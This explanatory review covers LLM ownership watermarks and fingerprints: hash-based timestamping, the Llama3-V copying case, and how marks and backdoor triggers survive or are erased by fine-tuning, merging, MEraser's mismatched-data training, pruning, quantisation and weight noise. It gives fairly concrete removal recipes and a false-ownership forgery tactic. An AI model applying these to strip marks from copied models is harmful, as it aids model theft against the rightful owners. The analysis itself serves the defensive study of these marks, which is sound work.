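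Dated records can distinguish the owner from a forger. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) requires each claimant to have made a timestamped commitment. Before releasing the model, the owner writes down the functions, the questions, the numbers and the rule for decoding them, and calculates a hash of this file. A hash is a short string that anyone with the file can compute. It reveals nothing practical about the file's contents, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash. The owner lodges the hash with a trusted third party, which records the date. In a dispute, the owner reveals the file, and the examiner recomputes the hash and compares it with the registered one. A forger needs the model before inventing a matching mark, so the forger's date comes later. The owner has to register before anyone else receives a copy, because a thief who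 obtained the model first could also register first.

Hashing can also stop a forger from choosing the mark. Yao and colleagues calculate the message from the secret key with a hash function, so a forger who adjusts the key to suit the weights changes the message unpredictably at every step. Their check uses the model's weights, while Chain & Hash, introduced in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024), uses questions and answers. According to *EverTracer* (2025), the owner writes natural questions and a hash assigns each one its own answer word. In one example from Nasery and colleagues, the question is about the thorny branches of a bougainvillea, and the planted answer is "Every".

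The owner of a function watermark could do the same by hashing a secret key together with the owner's name and the function's name, and turning the result into numbers from 0 to 127. A forger would have to try keys until the hash happened to produce numbers that the model already writes. The length of the list decides how hard that is:

- Two numbers, as in the formula y = sin(65x) + 73, take about 16,000 attempts.
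- Four numbers take about 268 million attempts, less than a second's work at ten billion attempts per second.
- Nine numbers take about 29 years at that speed, but only 11 days on a thousand such machines.

Two functions with nine numbers each, hashed from the same key, would put the search far out of reach.

Dates and the cross-check don't stop a claimant who plans ahead. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes an attack in which a dishonest developer finds questions that many independently trained models answer the same way, registers them with a timestamp, and later uses them to claim somebody else's model. For example, if many models demonstrate sorting with the same sample list from a popular tutorial, a developer who registered that list as a watermark would find it in all of them. An examiner can catch this by asking unrelated models the same questions, and can prevent it by accepting only marks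 that come from a hash, since nobody can make a hash produce a popular list.

### How the Llama3-V copy came to light

The best-known exposure of a copied model involved no planted watermark. Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images, came out on May 29, 2024, according to Caixin Global's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024). The Stanford students Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg developed it with Mustafa Aljadery. On June 2 a GitHub user pointed out that Llama3-V had the same structure and configuration file as MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which the Chinese company ModelBest had released in May.

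The evidence from the model's answers concerned the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of Chinese texts from the Warring States period (475–221 BC). China Daily reported that ModelBest had confirmed Llama3-V could read them. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor and ModelBest's chief scientist, said the team had scanned and labelled the slips word by word and had never published the data. He added that Llama3-V even made the same errors, according to Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*.

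The shared errors are the strongest evidence, because another team might learn to read the script from other sources but would be unlikely to misread the same characters in the same way. ModelBest's private data had accidentally worked like a watermark.

Nasery and colleagues credit black-box fingerprinting with forcing the model's withdrawal, but the evidence went beyond the questions, because critics could also inspect the public weights. Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* lists the matching structure and configuration file alongside the bamboo slips. An article on BestHub, a weaker source, describes two further tests. It says the testers could run MiniCPM's weights with Llama3-V's code after renaming the variables in the weights file, and that adding a little random noise to MiniCPM's weights gave a model that behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V. None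 of these comparisons would have been possible if the developers had offered Llama3-V only as a paid service. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into 'propaganda'* (2024) reported that Sharma and Garg apologised on June 3.

In November 2023, programmers accused an AI company founded by Kai-Fu Lee of copying the architecture of Meta's Llama, as Caixin Global notes. A matching architecture alone would have been weak evidence that the company copied the model itself, because two developers can use the same arrangement of layers and still train their own weights. A planted mark would distinguish copied weights from independently trained ones, since it passes to another model with the weights but not with the architecture.

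With Llama3-V, and again with Cursor's Composer 2 in 2026, the developers acknowledged the model's origin once others had pointed it out, so nobody had to persuade a judge that a certain number of expected answers to secret questions proves copying. If the developers denied it, the owner would need the registered marks and the unrelated control models from the start, and preferably a neutral party to ask the questions.

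## Removal by further training and by merging

The simplest attack on a function watermark is to keep training the copy on ordinary text, which requires no knowledge of the mark. Honest customers also fine-tune models, and Li and colleagues give this as one reason to test whether the mark survives further training.

### Why a mark fades

While the owner trains the model, training on the marked texts keeps adjusting the weights towards the right list of numbers. A later user's data contains no such texts, so nothing corrects a change that weakens the mark. Such changes are hard to avoid because each weight contributes to many behaviours. In their 2025 survey, Xu and colleagues describe this as fading, in which later training gradually overwrites the mark.

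How fast this happens depends partly on how much the new text surprises the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MEraser*, a paper on erasing marks, borrow a formula for this from earlier work on removing backdoors from classifiers. If a model trains on new inputs N, its answers to some other input X shift by

Δ(X) = ‖ K(X, N) · [K(N, N) + λI]⁻¹ · r ‖².

Here r is the residual, the gap between the answers in the new data and what the model would have answered. K(X, N) measures how much a weight change that affects the answers to N also affects the answer to X, and λ is a small stabilising constant. With one new example, K(X, N) = 0.2, K(N, N) = 1 and λ = 0, a residual of 0.1 shifts the answer to X by 0.02 and a residual of 0.9 shifts it by 0.18, before squaring. Training on text that the model already predicts well therefore does little damage to a mark, much less than training on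 text that contradicts what it has learned. The formula is only an approximation for large language models, because it assumes that training barely changes how the network's answers respond to changes in its weights.

*SEAL* (2025) offers a complementary explanation: fine-tuning preserves a model's general behaviour and gradually discards outliers, such as a trigger with a fixed reply. A function that contains a plausible list is less of an outlier than the reply "This is a watermarked output", but an invented name that always leads to the same nine numbers is still unusual.

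### Fine-tuning on Dolly

Li and colleagues fine-tuned on Dolly, without any marked texts, the models they had marked with "Watermark". They tested six models, each marked in three versions that used Alpaca, Code-Alpaca or Dolly as the external dataset. Across these 18 cases, the average extraction success rate (ESR) fell from 99.4% to 55.8%. The backdoor watermark ended at 44.7%.

The average combines two very different situations, because in six of the cases the attacker trained on the same dataset the owner used to mark the model.

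| External dataset used for marking | Function mark after fine-tuning on Dolly | Backdoor after fine-tuning on Dolly | Function mark after merging | Backdoor after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 45.1% | 40.3% | 77.4% | 60.7% |
| Code-Alpaca | 32.9% | 20.6% | 50.4% | 28.3% |
| Dolly | 89.3% | 73.4% | 8.9% | 30.6% |
| Published average | 55.8% | 44.7% | 45.6% | 39.8% |

The six function-marked models that had already trained on Dolly kept between 59.1% and 99.0%. The other 12 kept 39.0% on average, and the worst, Baize marked with Code-Alpaca, kept 7.3%. The gap may be because a model that has just learned Dolly has little left to learn from it, so its weights hardly change. Most attackers would fine-tune on data the model had not already trained on, as in the other 12 cases, so 39% is the better estimate of what survives.

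The function mark's lead over the backdoor also shrinks when each is measured against its starting success rate. In the same 12 cases, the backdoor's success rate fell to 30.4%, but it had started lower because the models marked with Code-Alpaca had learned it less reliably. The function mark kept 39% of its original success rate and the backdoor 37%. With Dolly as the external dataset, the function mark's advantage remains, at 90% against 74%.

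An ESR of 39% can understate how much of the watermark remains, because a reply counts as a success only if it contains the whole mark. A model that got each of the nine numbers right 90% of the time, independently, would write the complete list only 39% of the time. An owner who accepts seven correct numbers out of nine might count many of the failures as matches, but Li and colleagues do not report partial matches. Even the worst result, 8 hits in 110 questions, can count as evidence if the hits came from different functions.

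The test leaves out how long the attacker trained and how well the fine-tuned models still worked. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) shows that training length matters for a different kind of mark, a statistical signal that a model's weights produce in its text. Its experiments trained two marked models further on public web text and checked them at 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 steps. The detection rate fell mostly in the first 500 steps and then levelled off, and at 1,000 steps it was 60.4% for one model and 65.5% for the other. Two older marks of the same kind fell to between 17.2% and 38.5%. The levelling-off fits the residual account, since the new text surprises the model less as training goes on. If function marks behave alike, a short run achieves most of the removal, and an attacker who wants to remove much more has to change the data more than the duration.

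### Merging

Merging reuses training that somebody has already done. A common method, task arithmetic, starts from the base model *B* and adds the changes that each specialised model has made to it:

merged = B + ω₁(E₁ − B) + ω₂(E₂ − B),

where E₁ and E₂ are the specialised models and ω₁ and ω₂ set how much of each to keep. If E₁ carries a mark and ω₁ is 0.5, only half of the change that encodes the mark remains. The other model's changes also interfere with it.

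To test the interference without the dilution, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the unmarked models on Dolly with LoRA and added the resulting correction to the marked models at full strength. The ESR averaged 45.6% over the 18 cases. This time the owner was worse off when the datasets overlapped. The six models marked with Dolly had ESRs of only 2.7% to 15.4%, while the other 12 averaged 63.9%.

The same overlap protected those six models under fine-tuning. Li and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but merging may cause it by repeating the changes already made for Dolly. Fine-tuning starts from the marked model and stops changing the weights once they fit the data. The merged correction was computed on an unmarked model that had not been trained on Dolly, so it adds the full change again. If marking moved a weight by 0.1 for the mark and 0.3 for Dolly, adding another 0.3 for Dolly takes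 the total from 0.4 to 0.7, well past the point where the mark and the conversations were in balance. This overshoot might also harm the model's ordinary answers, but Li and colleagues give no benchmark scores for the merged models to test this.

In their view, the attack works only for someone who has the external dataset, which the owner keeps confidential. That holds if the owner uses private text. But Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and Dolly are all public, so an attacker could train a correction on each of the popular datasets and try them in turn. The attacker also needs an unmarked version of the model to train the corrections on. If the owner publishes only the marked model, the attacker won't have one unless the model derives from another public model, as Vicuna and Baize do from LLaMA.

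Backdoor marks survived diluted merging in some experiments but not in others. Zhang and colleagues merged marked copies of Llama-2-7B with WizardMath, a model specialised in mathematics. Instructional Fingerprinting, the older backdoor method with eight secret questions, disappeared at every ratio they report, whereas Chain & Hash, which gives each natural question its own answer word, kept 60% to 80%. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, merged marked models with clean ones at ratios of 4:6, 5:5 and 6:4. In most cases the marks survived in full. For Instructional Fingerprinting on Qwen2.5-7B, the mark survived in full at 4:6 and 6:4 but vanished completely at 5:5. A mark that survives both a lighter and a heavier dilution should survive the one in between, so the 5:5 result probably reflects a fault or an unstable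 test.

Owners can also use weight arithmetic to preserve a mark. A company that marks a base model and then fine-tunes it into several products may weaken the mark in all of them. The survey by Xu and colleagues describes methods that store the mark separately, either as the difference between the weights of a marked and an unmarked model or as a LoRA correction, and add it to each product after fine-tuning. The mark then doesn't have to survive the company's own training.

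### When the attacker knows the functions

In the tests so far, the attacker trains on text unrelated to the watermark. Li and colleagues also tested two better-informed attackers, who each fine-tuned the model on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca texts plus a varying number of purpose-made ones.

The attacker who knows the secret functions writes new texts about them with different numbers, in this case the codes for "TIFS" in place of "Watermark". For the backdoor, the equivalent attacker appends the secret trigger to ordinary requests and leaves the normal answers unchanged. These are the averages over six models:

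| Purpose-made texts | Function mark | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 95.6% |
| 2,000 | 80.9% | 24.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The function mark takes more texts to remove, but then it disappears quickly. On Baize and Vicuna v1.3, it fell from 100% after 2,000 texts to zero after 3,000. The test probably makes this drop look more sudden than it is, because the model always writes its most probable list. If the old list has a probability of 0.51 and the new one 0.49, the model writes the old list every time, and a little more training reverses the result.

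Three thousand texts for ten functions is 300 per function, which a short script can produce in seconds. The attack therefore takes little effort for anyone who has seen the owner's questions and the model's replies. The owner's first check will probably be the best one, so the owner should record it properly, with witnesses if possible, before the host has time to retrain.

### When the attacker knows only the method

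The other attacker has read the paper but does not know the functions. The attacker tries to remove the backdoor by planting a new one, with the trigger "Wow!" and the reply "Test output". The original backdoor disappeared from five of the six models after 3,000 texts, the smallest number tried, and from all six after 4,000. To remove the function mark, the attacker teaches the model new marked formulas. The original mark averaged 98.3% after 3,000 texts, 98.5% after 4,000, 90.6% after 5,000 and 71.2% after 6,000.

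Li and colleagues conclude that the function mark is robust to this attacker, but their results support a narrower claim. The decline was speeding up when they stopped at 6,000 texts, and what happens beyond that point is unknown. Results also varied widely between models by then, with Vicuna v1.3 keeping 97.2% and the larger Open-LLaMA 26.3%.

The comparison is also biased towards the function mark. Both the old and new backdoors use an unrelated phrase at the end of a request to trigger a fixed reply, so learning the new one interferes directly with the original. The new formulas are mathematics, while the original carriers are Python functions. An attacker who had read the paper would probably write Python functions that contain lists. The published names, from `sort_fun` to `max_fun`, follow a pattern based on common list operations. If 300 texts are enough for one function, an attacker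 could cover 200 plausible names with 60,000 short texts. Li and colleagues did not test this attack, which should worry an owner most. Names that follow no pattern are the obvious defence, though an outsider may find questions about them odd.

Watermarks that an owner inserts by editing the weights have the same weakness. Li and colleagues concede in *EditMark* that strong attacks, including adaptive ones, can remove their watermark.

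### Erasure without knowing the secret

MEraser is meant for an attacker who knows neither the method nor the trigger. It has two training phases:

1. *Erase.* Zhang and colleagues take 300 conversations in several languages and shuffle them so that each request gets the answer to a different one. They fine-tune the marked model on these mismatched pairs.
2. *Recover.* They fine-tune the result on 600 correct conversations from the same source, to repair the damage.

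The formula for fading explains the choice of mismatched pairs as training data. A model that has learned to answer sensibly predicts these pairs badly, so the residual is large and the weights move far, including those that hold the watermark. The watermark does not return in the second phase because the correct conversations contain no trace of it.

They tested three backdoor methods on three models with seven billion parameters each. The methods were Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash, and UTF, which uses vocabulary entries that seldom appeared in the model's training data. All nine marks fell from 100% to 0% after the first phase and stayed there. Removal depended largely on the mismatching. With 300 conversations in their proper order, Instructional Fingerprinting stayed at 100% on Llama-2-7B and UTF at 75%, and only Chain & Hash disappeared. Instructional Fingerprinting was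 also the hardest to erase with mismatched data. About 40% of it survived 100 mismatched conversations and about 14% survived 200.

Zhang and colleagues describe the model's performance as maintained, which is true of some marks and not of others. Perplexity on Llama-2-7B changed as follows:

| Mark | Marked model | After erasing | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 4.80 | 17.33 | 7.31 |
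| UTF | 9.31 | 5.35 | 4.48 |
| Chain & Hash | 6.71 | 5.53 | 4.65 |

The last two improved even during the erasing phase, apparently because marking had overfitted the model and the attack undid some of the overfitting. With Instructional Fingerprinting, perplexity ended 52% above the marked model's, and 68% and 114% above it on the other two models. By the paper's own standard, an attacker must keep more than 90% of the baseline accuracy. On Mistral-7B with UTF, accuracy fell short of this on two of five further benchmarks. The largest loss was on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy fell from 48.1% to 40.3%.

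The harder a mark is to erase, the more quality the model loses in the process. The attacker also can't tell when the mark is gone. Zhang and colleagues used between 5 and 50 passes through the mismatched data and learning rates that differed by a factor of ten, depending on how well each mark resisted. They could choose these settings because they had the triggers and could measure the result. Fu and colleagues, who re-tested MEraser in 2026, also object that it needs different settings for each marking method, and that these are difficult to find for a mark one can't observe. An attacker without the triggers can only train harder than necessary and accept the loss of quality.

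Zhang and colleagues also combine erasing with merging. They train a LoRA correction on the mismatched data, starting from the original, unmarked model, and then add it to any marked model derived from that original. This removed most marks completely, though UTF kept 37.5% in one case. Anyone could publish one such correction for a whole family of models.

### Would erasure work on a function mark?

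The marks that Zhang and colleagues erased did not include a function watermark. In their discussion, they name *Turning Your Strength into Watermark* as one of the methods that MEraser "could potentially" influence, but they do not pursue this further.

The closest evidence comes from the re-test by Fu and colleagues, which included a method called ImF. Its secret questions read naturally and its answers make sense as replies, with the ownership information hidden in the wording. ImF resembles a Python function with a name in its list much more than a gibberish trigger does. MEraser removed the ImF mark completely from both Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and removed between 90% and 100% of the other two marks. So sensible content alone does not protect a mark against this attack. A function mark might survive better because the owner trains it in with hundreds of examples for each of several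 functions, among thousands of ordinary conversations, whereas Fu and colleagues used ten question-and-answer pairs per model. An owner can test this before release by running MEraser on the marked model and then asking the questions that should trigger the mark.

Work on image classifiers suggests caution about marks that share features with ordinary skills. *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies marks that use the same internal features as the classifier's real work. These marks had looked safe because eight earlier removal methods failed against them, but the methods failed because they were a poor fit for such marks. Xiao and colleagues then strongly altered ordinary images, gave them random labels, retrained the classifier on them together with some correct examples, and reset its last layer. Like MEraser, this attack relies on deliberately wrong answers. It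 cut the success rate of every existing mark they tested by at least 88.79%, and for one of them, accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.54%.

Companies have good reason to clean downloaded models of malicious backdoors, and doing so may also erase the owner's watermark as a side effect. *BackFlush* (2026) plants a known backdoor in a suspect model and then trains the model to forget it, which removes unknown backdoors as well. When the forgetting step maximised the model's error on the planted examples, it removed both the backdoors and the owner's watermark. A gentler step, which rotates the model's internal representations of the planted examples, removed the backdoors but left the watermark readable. A company with no interest in preserving the watermark would have little reason to choose the gentler step, unless the harsher one also damaged the model.

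### Invented facts after further training

Cui and colleagues planted a fact about a fictitious dessert, the Heritage Pie, in a model, and further training weakened this watermark only slightly. After the model had trained on 1,000 documents about the pie, the z-score comparing the planted fact with false versions of it was −5.4. After one pass of fine-tuning on TriviaQA's quiz questions, it was −4.6, still far beyond the threshold for significance.

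Several differences might explain why the pie survived so well when Li and colleagues' functions lost more than half their success rate:

- *Repetition and variety.* Each of the 1,000 documents describes the pie in different words, so the model can't rely on one sequence of tokens and has to connect the name with the ingredients. Li and colleagues give the same code as the answer every time. Cui and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that random strings fade more than natural-language facts in later training, and a list of nine codes is closer to a random string.
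- *The later training.* One pass over quiz questions is mild, and answering such questions is itself practice in recalling facts. Dolly contains general conversations, which exercise recall much less.
- *The measurement.* The z-score registers any remaining preference for okra over other vegetables, however slight. The ESR requires nine numbers in a row. A mark could lose much of its strength and still give a respectable z-score while its ESR fell to zero.

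The last difference may account for much of the gap. The model answered 76.5% of direct questions correctly after fine-tuning, but Cui and colleagues do not report its accuracy before fine-tuning, so the loss in recall is unknown. They also tested only one fact on one model, and nobody has tried to remove the fact about the pie using mismatched data or documents that list different ingredients.

In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) test their method against a stronger set of later training runs. They invented two families with six members in all, described them in more than 300 short narratives, and trained three models on these for 300 passes. To check a suspect model, the owner gives it the first half of each narrative and measures how closely its continuation matches the real second half. The score is the probability that a secret narrative gets a closer match than an unrelated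 text, so 50% is chance. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, ShareGPT or Dolly, the scores ranged from 62% to 100%, while results for two backdoor methods mostly fell to zero. On Llama-2-7B, the score stayed near 100% after merging with WizardMath.

These figures are not directly comparable, because a removed backdoor scores 0% while a removed family scores about 50%. The lowest result after fine-tuning, 62% for Llama-2-7B on Dolly, is only slightly above the 55% that the unmarked model scored. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, between 92% and 100%, are convincing.

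The backdoors' collapse in the same experiment is harder to accept at face value, because other groups found the opposite:

| Mark and model | Later training | Kept in *KinGuard* | Kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting, Llama-2-7B | ShareGPT, about 6,000 conversations | 0% | 100% (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Instructional Fingerprinting, Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca, about 52,000 conversations | 12.5% | 100% (Fu and colleagues) |
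| Chain & Hash, Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca, about 52,000 conversations | 0% | 100% (Fu and colleagues) |

Fu and colleagues trained on a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4, and the groups may have differed in how firmly they planted the marks and how hard they trained afterwards. Three researchers worked on both *KinGuard* and *MEraser*, so unfamiliarity with the methods does not explain the first row. A single survival rate is weak evidence about a marking method unless the strength of both the marking and the later training is reported with it. This applies equally to the 39% for function marks.

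### Other marks that held up

Chen and colleagues, whose generator produces a mark from a description, fine-tuned ten marked copies of each model for three passes. Nearly all copies with three or seven billion weights kept the mark, but a few copies of the smaller models lost it. The test was the same lenient one as before, which does not require a complete match. *PREE* (2025) reports that an edited mark stayed above 50% after training on the same three datasets as in *KinGuard*.

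Marks that spread their evidence over many answers can remain detectable even when each answer loses most of its signal, whereas a function mark depends on a few replies. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) trains a statistical preference for certain tokens into answers on one subject. Its mark stayed detectable after fine-tuning, but the owner needs about 1,000 queries to read it.

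*PathMark* (2026) puts the mark in the routing of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. After an attacker trained a second mark into the model for ten passes, the original was still readable 99% of the time and the second 97% of the time. Perplexity rose only from 12.5 to 13.1. The test shows that adding a mark is a poor way to remove one, much as Li and colleagues found with their new formulas. It does not cover an attacker who trains on mismatched data.

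Most of the durable marks have the same gap. *EverTracer*, which proves ownership from text the model has memorised, survived pruning and merging in the paper's own tests, but the paper describes its resistance to MEraser as unclear.

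## Removal by pruning, quantisation and weight noise

A host can also attack a watermark without training the copy or knowing the mark, by deleting some of the copy's weights, rounding them, or adding random numbers to them.

### How pruning selects weights

For their pruning test, Li and colleagues chose Wanda, whose name is short for "weights and activations". A layer of a language model multiplies a table of weights by a list of input numbers, and the weight W_ij sets how strongly input *j* affects output *i*. The user of Wanda runs a sample of ordinary text through the model, records the values that each input takes, and gives every weight the score

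S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖,

where ‖X_j‖, the norm of input *j*, is the square root of the sum of its squared values over all the tokens in the sample. For each output, the user then deletes the weights with the lowest scores.

In a made-up layer with four inputs and two outputs, if input 1 takes the values 1, 2 and 2 across a sample of three tokens, its norm is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
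|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm on ordinary text | 3 | 5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Weights to output 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Their scores | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| Weights to output 2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Their scores | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.8 |

At 50% pruning, output 1 loses inputs 3 and 4, and output 2 loses inputs 1 and 3. The deleted weights include the largest in the table, 0.9, because input 3 is almost always near zero on ordinary text. Magnitude pruning, a simpler rule that deletes the weights closest to zero, would have kept it.

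Now suppose input 3 responds mainly to the owner's secret question and takes the value 2 when someone asks it. Input 3 then adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to output 1 before pruning and nothing afterwards. Pruning hardly changes the output on ordinary text, because input 3 contributed almost nothing there. A watermark stored this way would be easy to prune without harming the model.

Some classifier marks seem to occupy separate parts of the network. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTracer*, mapped activity inside an image classifier whose watermark used abstract images as secret inputs, and found that these images and ordinary photographs activated different regions. They use this to explain why a stolen copy trained on ordinary queries loses the mark. A function watermark probably overlaps more with the parts of the network used for ordinary tasks, because language models often write Python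 lists, and only the function's name and its particular numbers are rare.

### Rounding and noise

The simplest 8-bit format sets its step size to the largest weight in a table divided by 127, and stores each weight as a whole number of steps. If the largest weight is 0.7, the step is about 0.0055. A weight of 0.21 becomes 38 steps, or 0.209, and a weight of 0.24 becomes 44 steps, or 0.243. With 4 bits, the whole numbers run only from −7 to 7, so the step is 0.1 and both weights become 0.2. If the owner's training had moved a weight from 0.21 to 0.24, the 8-bit copy would keep the change and the 4-bit copy would lose it.

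Rounding can also enlarge a change. When weights are rounded to one decimal place, a move from 0.24 to 0.26 becomes a move from 0.2 to 0.3. Over thousands of weights, such errors partly cancel. Practical 4-bit formats introduce smaller errors than this example because they set a separate scale for each small block of weights. The common format NF4 also places its 16 levels closer together near zero, where most weights lie.

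In a noise attack, the host adds independent normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each weight. For an input vector x, this shifts each output of the layer by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖x‖, which is 0.35 when σ = 0.0035 and ‖x‖ = 100. Rounding errors have a standard deviation of about the step size divided by √12, or 0.0016 in the 8-bit example. That is less than half the noise that Li and colleagues needed to remove their mark, which helps explain why 8-bit storage is usually harmless.

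Weight noise does not depend on a weight's size or use, so it cannot target the watermark. It helps an attacker only if the watermark is more fragile than the model's other abilities.

### The tests on function marks

Li and colleagues quantised their marked models to 8 bits (Int8) and then asked the usual 110 questions. The extraction success rate averaged 99.1%, down from 99.4% before quantisation, and the lowest rate among the 18 cases was 96.3%, or 106 correct answers. They did not try 4-bit quantisation, which an owner should test before release because many people run models in that format.

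The backdoor watermark averaged 77.0% after the same treatment, but quantisation may not have caused the drop. Most of the loss was in models marked with Dolly. Vicuna v1.5, for example, scored 39.0%, but it had scored about as low in one of its two unquantised tests.

Pruning and noise did remove the function mark, at a price. Li and colleagues pruned three models in stages up to 60%, and added noise of increasing strength to the attention and feed-forward layers of three, two of which were also in the pruning test. These are the results at the strongest settings, with the losses in percentage points:

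| Attack | Function mark | MMLU | BLiMP | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 60% of weights deleted | Almost gone | −10.0 | −5.9 | −8.8 |
| Noise with σ = 0.0035 | Largely gone | −15.6 | −14.5 | −11.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to ruin the model to remove the mark. The MMLU losses are worse than they look, because guessing scores 25% on that test. The three models in the pruning test averaged about 40% on MMLU when marked in the standard way. A loss of ten points would leave them at about 30%, removing about two thirds of their margin over guessing. The same calculation for the models in the noise test gives a fall from about 44% to 28%.

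The pruning results may not apply to function marks in general. The mark was only 32 bits long, enough for four letters, while the fine-tuning and merging tests used the nine letters of "Watermark". Shorter lists survive damage better. If a model gets each number right 80% of the time and errors are independent, it produces a full list of four 41% of the time and a full list of nine only 13%. Marked texts also made up 20% of the external dataset, four times the share in the other tests, so the models had far more training on the mark. A standard mark might disappear at a lower pruning level, where the model is still useful.

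Li and colleagues also do not report any attempt to repair the pruned models. A real attacker could regain some of the lost ability by briefly training the pruned model on ordinary text, as in the recovery phase of MEraser. The losses in the table are therefore closer to an upper limit on the ability an attacker's model would lose than to an estimate of it.

A smaller uncertainty is whether the pruning was random, as the caption of the pruning figure says, or used Wanda, as the text says. The scores fit Wanda better, since removing 60% of the weights at random would probably lower the score on a test of basic grammar by more than 5.9 points.

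### Edited marks on a 2026 model

The widest comparison of marks under compression covers trigger-answer pairs, most of them written into the weights by model editing. In July 2026, Cui, Li and colleagues, who developed LCFEdit, compared it with five other methods on Qwen3.5-9B. They fine-tuned each marked model for one pass on 6,000 examples of general instructions (Alpaca) or mathematics, stored it at 8 or 4 bits, or deleted the 30% or 40% of weights closest to zero. These are the percentages of triggers that still drew the right answer:

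| Method | Before | Alpaca | Mathematics | 8-bit | 4-bit | 30% pruned | 40% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning | 49.2 | 52.3 | 59.9 | 66.7 | 53.0 | 37.1 | 6.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.7 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 64.8 | 63.3 | 35.3 | 7.7 |
| PREE | 90.2 | 66.7 | 74.2 | 78.0 | 71.2 | 48.5 | 6.8 |
| FPEdit | 94.7 | 78.0 | 84.9 | 90.2 | 87.9 | 59.9 | 8.3 |
| MCEdit | 98.5 | 82.6 | 91.7 | 92.4 | 91.7 | 62.9 | 11.4 |
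| LCFEdit | 99.6 | 87.8 | 93.8 | 95.2 | 94.7 | 68.1 | 17.0 |

Quantisation did little harm to the four best-learned marks, apart from PREE's. Fine-tuning on mathematics did less harm than fine-tuning on general instructions. The LoRA row was already doubtful because its scores repeat across models, and its success rate also rises after four of the six attacks.

Pruning was much more damaging. LCFEdit fell from 99.6% to 68.1% at 30% pruning and 17.0% at 40%, and every other method fell below 12%. Cui, Li and colleagues call heavy pruning a limitation of all the methods, and say a concentrated change is hard to preserve when so many weights are removed.

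The comparison does not show whether a host would find a model pruned this far acceptable, because Cui, Li and colleagues measured ability only on the marked models before any attack. The tests on function marks suggest that deleting 40% of the weights with Wanda would lower the MMLU score by less than the ten points lost at 60%. But Cui, Li and colleagues used magnitude pruning, which generally harms a language model more than Wanda does at the same level, and they did not repair the models afterwards. Until someone measures the loss of ability, the 17% is not evidence that the attack does either little or great harm to the model.

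A success rate of 17% may also be enough to show ownership. LCFEdit planted 132 trigger-answer pairs, so about 22 still worked on average. An unrelated model would rarely give even one of the arbitrary answers, so 22 would be strong evidence. But Indonesian, Vietnamese and Turkish accounted for about 70% of the surviving pairs, and no Hindi or Thai trigger still worked. An owner who had used only one of the 12 languages could have kept more than half of the mark or lost all of it.

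These differences are difficult to reconcile with the Digital Island hypothesis. Cui, Li and colleagues expected that weights serving less common languages would be less likely to be pruned. But magnitude pruning considers only a weight's size, so it does not specifically protect them, and Wanda would tend to delete weights whose input activations are small on a sample of mostly English text.

### Why two 40% pruning tests disagree

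Much the same group had tested three of these editing methods before, and one of its models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, was the same. In those tests, Li, Yi and colleagues pruned with RIA, which resembles Wanda in taking account of how active each input is. The results at 40% pruning are hardly recognisable as the same attack:

| Method | Before, magnitude test | 40% magnitude pruning | Before, RIA test | 40% RIA pruning |
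|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 55.3 | 2.1 | 77.2 | 61.6 |
| FPEdit | 89.1 | 8.3 | 97.6 | 74.6 |
| MCEdit | 90.7 | 9.9 | 100.0 | 90.0 |

Li, Yi and colleagues also planted ten pairs per model instead of 132, and for MCEdit they accepted any of several answers to each trigger. This lenient scoring cannot explain FPEdit's 66-point gap, because FPEdit has only one right answer per trigger. The choice of pruning rule is the most likely cause.

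If so, the result counts against the idea that pruning removes marks mainly because ordinary text seldom uses their weights. If that were the main reason, pruning by measured use should have removed more marks than magnitude pruning, but it removed far fewer. A simpler explanation is that magnitude pruning does more damage to the whole model, including the mark. Comparing ability scores after each kind of pruning would test this.

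The two papers agree much more closely on quantisation than on pruning. At 4 bits, FPEdit on the same Llama model kept 83.3% in one paper and 82.8% in the other. These figures are probably close because both groups used the same standard format, whereas "40% pruning" can refer to several procedures with very different effects.

The results also depend on the model. On Qwen-3-8B, FPEdit kept only 15.0% at 4 bits and 7.6% at 40% RIA pruning. Wang and colleagues, who developed FPEdit, had found an average of 99.5% at 4 bits on four other models. Their pruning tests stopped at 20%, where the average was 90.0%, down from 100% at 15% pruning.

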